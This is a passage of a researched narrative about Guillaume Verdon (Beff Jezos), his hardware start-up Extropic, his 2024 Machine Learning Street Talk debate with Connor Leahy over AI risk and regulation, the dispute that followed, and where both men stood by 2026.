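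Verdon's background was in theoretical physics. He studied at McGill University, the University of Waterloo and the Perimeter Institute, and worked on information theory and black holes. He told Fridman he had hoped to find a few equations describing the whole universe, but came to think people would get further by building machines to help them understand it. That led him to quantum machine learning, which uses quantum computers to learn patterns in data, including data about quantum systems that ordinary computers struggle to represent.

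As a doctoral student at Waterloo, Verdon founded the project that became TensorFlow Quantum, Google's software library for combining machine learning with quantum computing. He then joined Google Quantum AI, and later led quantum technology in the physics and AI team at X (not the social network), the research laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Staff there couldn't discuss their projects even with other Google employees. Verdon said he kept this habit of secrecy when he started his own company.

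He left, sold his car, moved in with his parents and spent about $100,000 on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. By then he had decided that quantum mechanics, which governs the very small, was the wrong physics for the scale of everyday life. He thought the important theory there was thermodynamics, and he also based e/acc on it.

Extropic made its public debut on 4 December, three days after the article, by announcing that it had raised $14.1 million. Extropic (2023) explained that engineers normally spend a lot of space, time and energy suppressing noise in their devices, and that it wanted to use the noise instead. The idea suits generative AI because these models depend on random sampling. An ordinary chip has to imitate randomness by calculation, whereas the natural jitter of a physical device could in principle supply it efficiently.

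Several members of the team had left quantum computing because the expected date for useful machines kept moving back. Those who left included the chief technology officer, Trevor McCourt, who had worked with Verdon on TensorFlow Quantum, and Christopher Chamberland, who had designed quantum computers at Amazon and IBM.

BetaKit's *Founded by Alphabet alums, Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic* called the announcement cryptic and light on technical detail. It also noted that The Information had reported that summer on the company's plan for a chip to run large language models, so Extropic was not completely unknown before the Forbes article. Extropic did not announce a superconducting prototype processor until March 2024 (TechPowerUp, 2024), so in December 2023 outsiders could judge the company only by Verdon's record and his investors' confidence.

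### The December interviews

On 8 December Verdon gave his side of the story to people who knew him. In Upstream's *E36* (2023), he and Bayeslord talked with Erik Torenberg, Dan Romero and Nathan Labenz, with whom they had argued about AI safety on Moment of Zen in March, and with the writer Antonio García Martínez. They spent about a quarter of an hour on the unmasking and on why journalists should get to decide who stays anonymous. They spent most of the remaining time, which was more than an hour, on e/acc's future, the concentration of AI in a few companies, cryptocurrency and Extropic's hardware.

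Fridman's interview, released on 29 December, reached a far wider audience. In it, Verdon argued that a pseudonym lets people judge an idea without regard to the speaker's job or past achievements. He had enjoyed building a following from nothing, and compared it to restarting a video game already knowing how to beat it. He also feared that powerful people now knew where to apply pressure if they wanted to silence him.

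Fridman asked whether protecting anonymous accounts would also protect large numbers of bots run by language models. Verdon replied that AI systems would eventually make good points about how to run civilisation, and asked why free speech should be only for "biological intelligences". This was consistent with his view that intelligence needn't be human. He didn't offer a way to tell bots from people, or answer Fridman's worry that one person controlling many accounts could drown out everyone else.

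Mollman, writing in Fortune, picked out a different passage, in which Verdon defended billionaires. Verdon compared their influence to "proof-of-stake voting", a system in some cryptocurrencies that gives more say to people who hold more coins. He argued that founders such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos had shown they could invest well over decades, whereas politicians won elections by speaking well on television.

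### What the naming changed

After 1 December, people could judge Verdon's arguments about chips knowing what his business was. When he called for a new kind of AI hardware in March 2023, he had already founded a company to build it. A cap on computing power like the one Leahy wanted could shrink the market for any new AI chip, including his.

Tan, whose use of the e/acc label had helped make the movement respectable, was an investor in Verdon's company, Extropic. So was Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, whom The New Atlantis counted among the technology figures e/acc had attracted. They may have invested because they liked Verdon's ideas or because they thought the physics was promising, but either way their investments are relevant to judging how much independent support he had.

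Verdon ran an AI hardware start-up, which is a better reason for naming him than the number of his followers. Forbes could have mentioned the start-up without naming him, but readers couldn't have checked the claim, and anyone who followed the industry might soon have guessed who he was. His business interest doesn't make his arguments wrong. Leahy also ran a company in the field he wanted governments to regulate, though he had always argued under his own name.

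The exposure doesn't seem to have harmed Verdon much in the short term. He had funding, a much larger audience and a scientific career that made him harder to dismiss. Someone without wealthy backers might have fared much worse, so Solana's and Alexander's objections don't depend on what happened to Verdon. Bayeslord stayed anonymous. Verdon kept using the Jezos name alongside his own, and within days of the article people were offering to debate him.

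## How the debate was agreed, and what became of the quarrel

In the first week of December 2023, days after the Forbes article, Verdon said he would debate Leahy. He had earlier backed out of a debate with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and then turned down the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Zvi Mowshowitz's account is the only source for this sequence. He wrote it that same week about posts his readers could look up, so he probably had the order right. His view of Verdon's motives deserves more caution, because he was one of Verdon's harshest critics.

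### The offers Verdon refused

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the one-sentence statement on extinction Leahy had signed in May. Mowshowitz gives no date or reason for Verdon's withdrawal. Verdon may have been reluctant, or may just have disagreed about terms.

He says more about Patel, who interviews AI researchers at length and whose show Verdon had earlier been eager to appear on. After the Forbes article, Patel offered to debate Verdon. Verdon refused any form of debate and, as Mowshowitz read the reply, accused Patel of running a cryptocurrency grift. Patel then offered to drop the moderator and stream the debate live, to prevent complaints about bias or misleading editing, but Verdon still refused.

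Mowshowitz called this a pattern, but Verdon hadn't avoided critics in general. He had argued about AI safety with Nathan Labenz and others on Moment of Zen in March, and debated Shapira in an X Space in September. Both times, though, he was still anonymous and had Bayeslord with him. He would have had to debate Patel alone and under his own name, while his investors and the press were watching. That might explain some of his reluctance, though within days he agreed to debate Leahy under much the same conditions.

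Eliezer Yudkowsky was another possible opponent, but he doubted that he and Verdon disagreed about any facts. One of Mowshowitz's readers replied that a debate might be quite valuable even if it only established this. It would have been valuable because Verdon's defenders denied that he expected AI to wipe people out, and Verdon himself had not yet given anyone a clear answer. Another reader expected the debate with Leahy to clear this up.

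Both men said the debate was on, and traders on a prediction market put the chance of it happening at 83%. Nobody had announced a moderator. Mowshowitz suggested Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee with a large following on X, or Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin had just published a version of techno-optimism that Mowshowitz considered a possible way forward for both camps.

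### How Machine Learning Street Talk staged it

The two men debated on Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a technical podcast and video channel run by Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar. Leahy had debated George Hotz there in August, so it was a natural place for him to suggest, but it is not known who proposed it. Neither MLST nor Mowshowitz explains how the channel came to host the debate or whether the two men agreed on any terms beforehand.

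The recording, MLST's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), came out on 3 February and lasts about three hours. In the title, the channel called Verdon a leader and Leahy a "doomer", a pejorative term, and in the description it introduced Leahy as the world's second-most famous AI doomer. But when it released more footage in April, its hosts added that they endorsed neither man and considered both views "quite extreme".

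The format was loose. Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) had begun the Hotz debate with an opening statement of about six minutes from each man, but the chapter list for the new debate has no opening statements, and the first question starts about a minute and a half in. The host hardly spoke after that. Mowshowitz, who took notes on the whole recording, thought the host intervened well when he did. The Society Library, a nonprofit that breaks public arguments into claims and the reasons for and against each, also worked on the debate, and MLST linked to its map of the arguments.

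The debate opened with a quarter of an hour on whether any technology should be banned, a question that challenged e/acc's rule that faster is better. If Verdon said no, he would have to defend every weapon and poison anyone could invent. If he said yes, he would have accepted the principle behind Leahy's proposals, and they could move on to whether AI belonged among the technologies to ban.

The next eight minutes were about leaded gasoline. Oil companies began adding lead to fuel in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and they kept selling it for decades although lead was a known poison that damages children's brains. Leaded fuel did what drivers wanted, and most of the people it harmed weren't the ones choosing which fuel to buy. Governments had to get rid of it because competition between fuel companies didn't. This is a problem for the view that markets favour whatever is good for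 civilisation.

But Verdon could also use the example of leaded gasoline, because people noticed the harm and corrected the mistake. MLST's next chapter covers false vacuum collapse, which nobody could correct. In some theories of physics, empty space could drop into a lower energy state, and the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Someone who would ban a device that triggered this has to say whether advanced AI is more like that device or leaded gasoline.

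The two men didn't reach a chapter on AI itself until almost an hour in. They had already spent ten minutes on Hume's objection. The longest chapter, at about 36 minutes, was on institutions and regulation. This was probably a sensible use of the time, since their disagreement about AI depended heavily on whom they trusted to control it.

### In the room and on X

Mowshowitz had expected much worse, but he thought it was a good discussion, and both participants said so too. He found that he, Leahy and Verdon had remarkably similar pictures of how the world works, with a few differences that changed what they thought people should do. Leahy remarked on the similarity during the debate. Mowshowitz also credited Verdon with asking Leahy excellent questions, many of which had no good answers.

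Mowshowitz still had complaints, which he sorted by describing three versions of Jezos. The first was reasonable, and would weigh costs against benefits and admit that growth wasn't his only goal. The second would make a modest claim, swap it for a much stronger one a minute later and then go back again, often with a phrase like "all we are saying is". (Leahy and Verdon each used the term "bait and switch" in the debate.) Mowshowitz said he would welcome a civil discussion with either of these two. The third existed only on X, and Mowshowitz described him with a string of insults, one partly starred out. Since Mowshowitz was himself complaining about abuse at the time, the insults are a fair sign of how far the tone had slipped on both sides.

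Verdon later gave an explanation that fits this picture quite well. In mid-2026 he spoke to the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, at a conference in Berkeley where many of the people around him feared an AI catastrophe. He described Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" whom he hadn't wanted people to associate with his actual demeanour. He said X's algorithm rewarded violent agreement and violent disagreement, so people split into two groups at opposite extremes on any subject. In 2022 he could see only one such group on AI, the people who feared it. Whatever his own position was, he decided to argue from the opposite extreme so that a second group would form there.

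He also had a practical reason. Careful posts took a long time to write and few people read them, while he could publish a hundred short ones a day and reach far more people. He saw this as a war for space in people's minds, because policy follows opinion, and he was happy to leave nuance to podcasts. He said that people who met him found him a warm Canadian who could often persuade them.

Verdon gave this explanation more than two years later, when he had good reason to present the abuse as a plan. But he had told Forbes something similar in 2023, and his conduct in the debate suggests he could drop the persona when he wanted to. He didn't confine it entirely to the internet, though. When Hsu asked what he would say to a worried stranger at a party, Verdon joked that he would first ask whether they had an anxiety disorder.

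When someone argues in character, other people can't tell which statements to take seriously. One reader on LessWrong thought Mowshowitz had got Verdon's position wrong in December despite all the time he had spent on it, and blamed the tone of the quarrel. Another found Mowshowitz incurious because so much of his post was about what Yudkowsky thought Verdon believed. These criticisms are reasonable, but Verdon had deliberately made it hard to tell what he believed.

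### The accusation that Leahy had called for violence

After the debate came out, Verdon accused Leahy on X of grandstanding. The complaint had some merit. MLST's chapter on what Leahy himself would do begins about an hour and forty minutes in. Mowshowitz agreed that the first two hours examined Verdon's beliefs far more than Leahy's and that some of Leahy's questions were close to traps, although he thought they had a clear purpose. He also thought the imbalance was appropriate, because most people following the quarrel already knew where Leahy stood. Verdon invited Yudkowsky to debate him next.

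He then went much further and said Leahy had been calling for violence. According to Mowshowitz, he also kept calling his opponents future terrorists, whatever they said or did.

Leahy made the remark while arguing that society has to limit competition. Companies may undercut each other on price but not burn down each other's factories, and if they try, the police will stop them by force. Political theorists call this the state's monopoly on violence, meaning that citizens give up the use of force against one another and leave it to a government bound by law. Mowshowitz took Leahy to be describing this arrangement, in which people can compete with words and products because the state keeps the peace.

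He considered the accusation obvious nonsense, and he was right that describing how laws work is not a call to attack anyone. The best evidence is that Verdon, during the debate, called Leahy's example unwise but showed no real sign of alarm. Mowshowitz agreed that it was unwise. Leahy hadn't needed the example, and it gave Verdon an opening to criticize him.

Verdon could have objected, more fairly, that the cap on computing power Leahy wanted would only work if the state was willing to use force against people who broke it. That was worth arguing about for someone who feared concentrated power as much as Verdon did. But the same objection applies to nearly every law, including the ones that protect Verdon's company, and it has nothing to do with private violence. Verdon's idea of an instrumental character might excuse a lot of memes, but it doesn't excuse telling tens of thousands of followers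 that a named man had called for violence.

MLST published more of Verdon's side, but that material doesn't cover this dispute. MLST's bonus episode *Connor Leahy* (2024) came out on 21 April and ends with a joint interview of about 24 minutes, recorded on the day of the debate, before Verdon made the accusation. The episode's listed topics include whether AI will widen the gap between rich and poor and how to give people equal access to opportunity, which are closer to Verdon's usual themes than to Leahy's. The rest of the episode, nearly an hour, is mostly about Leahy and his colleague Daniel Clothiaux, and includes a couple of minutes of Leahy on e/acc and Verdon.

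### Criticism of Leahy's manner

Some people who shared Leahy's fears disliked how he expressed them. One LessWrong reader was "not really fond" of his combative public persona, which reminded them of a culture war, and doubted that it would do more good than harm. They said Yudkowsky's awkwardness in the 2000s was much milder than Leahy's combativeness, yet it had left about a dozen people who still spent far too much of their time hating him. They thought Nick Bostrom, by contrast, attracted little mockery. They admitted that Leahy's admirers would probably look back on the persona fondly if everything turned out well.

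Others worried about their own side as a whole. One reader thought a tribal conflict with e/acc was beginning to damage the judgement of people in AI safety, and proposed that they publicly correct bad arguments against e/acc as readily as bad arguments against themselves. Another wanted only calm, polished spokespeople and advised everyone to leave Twitter. This reader cited a scientist in the film *Don't Look Up* who loses her temper on television and helps to doom the world, but someone objected that a film is not evidence.

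Mowshowitz was kinder to Leahy, whom he found consistent and straightforward, though extreme compared with most people. Criticism of Leahy is also much milder than criticism of Verdon. Nobody accused Leahy of making things up about his opponent, and his worst mistake in the debate was using an example that was easy to twist.

Leahy hasn't become much gentler about the ideas. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, an interview from about the beginning of July 2026, the host asked about the theory that humans exist only to start up a more advanced form of machine life. Leahy said he had been in more than one fight about it, and called it sociopathic and the kind of thing a Marvel villain would say. He was working in Washington by then and had cut his long hair to suit his audience there, and he joked that the city was domesticating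 him.

### Their positions since

Verdon told Manifold that e/acc had won, at least for now, and that he no longer opposed all central control. He still wanted no regulation of AI until people understood the technology better, and he thought both America and China would secretly break any agreement to pause. Leahy, who led Conjecture until 2026, is now US executive director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligent AI, and he told Modern CTO that creating such a system should be a crime. By late August, according to *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026), he was arguing for a worldwide ban because superintelligence would be an adversary to whichever country built it.
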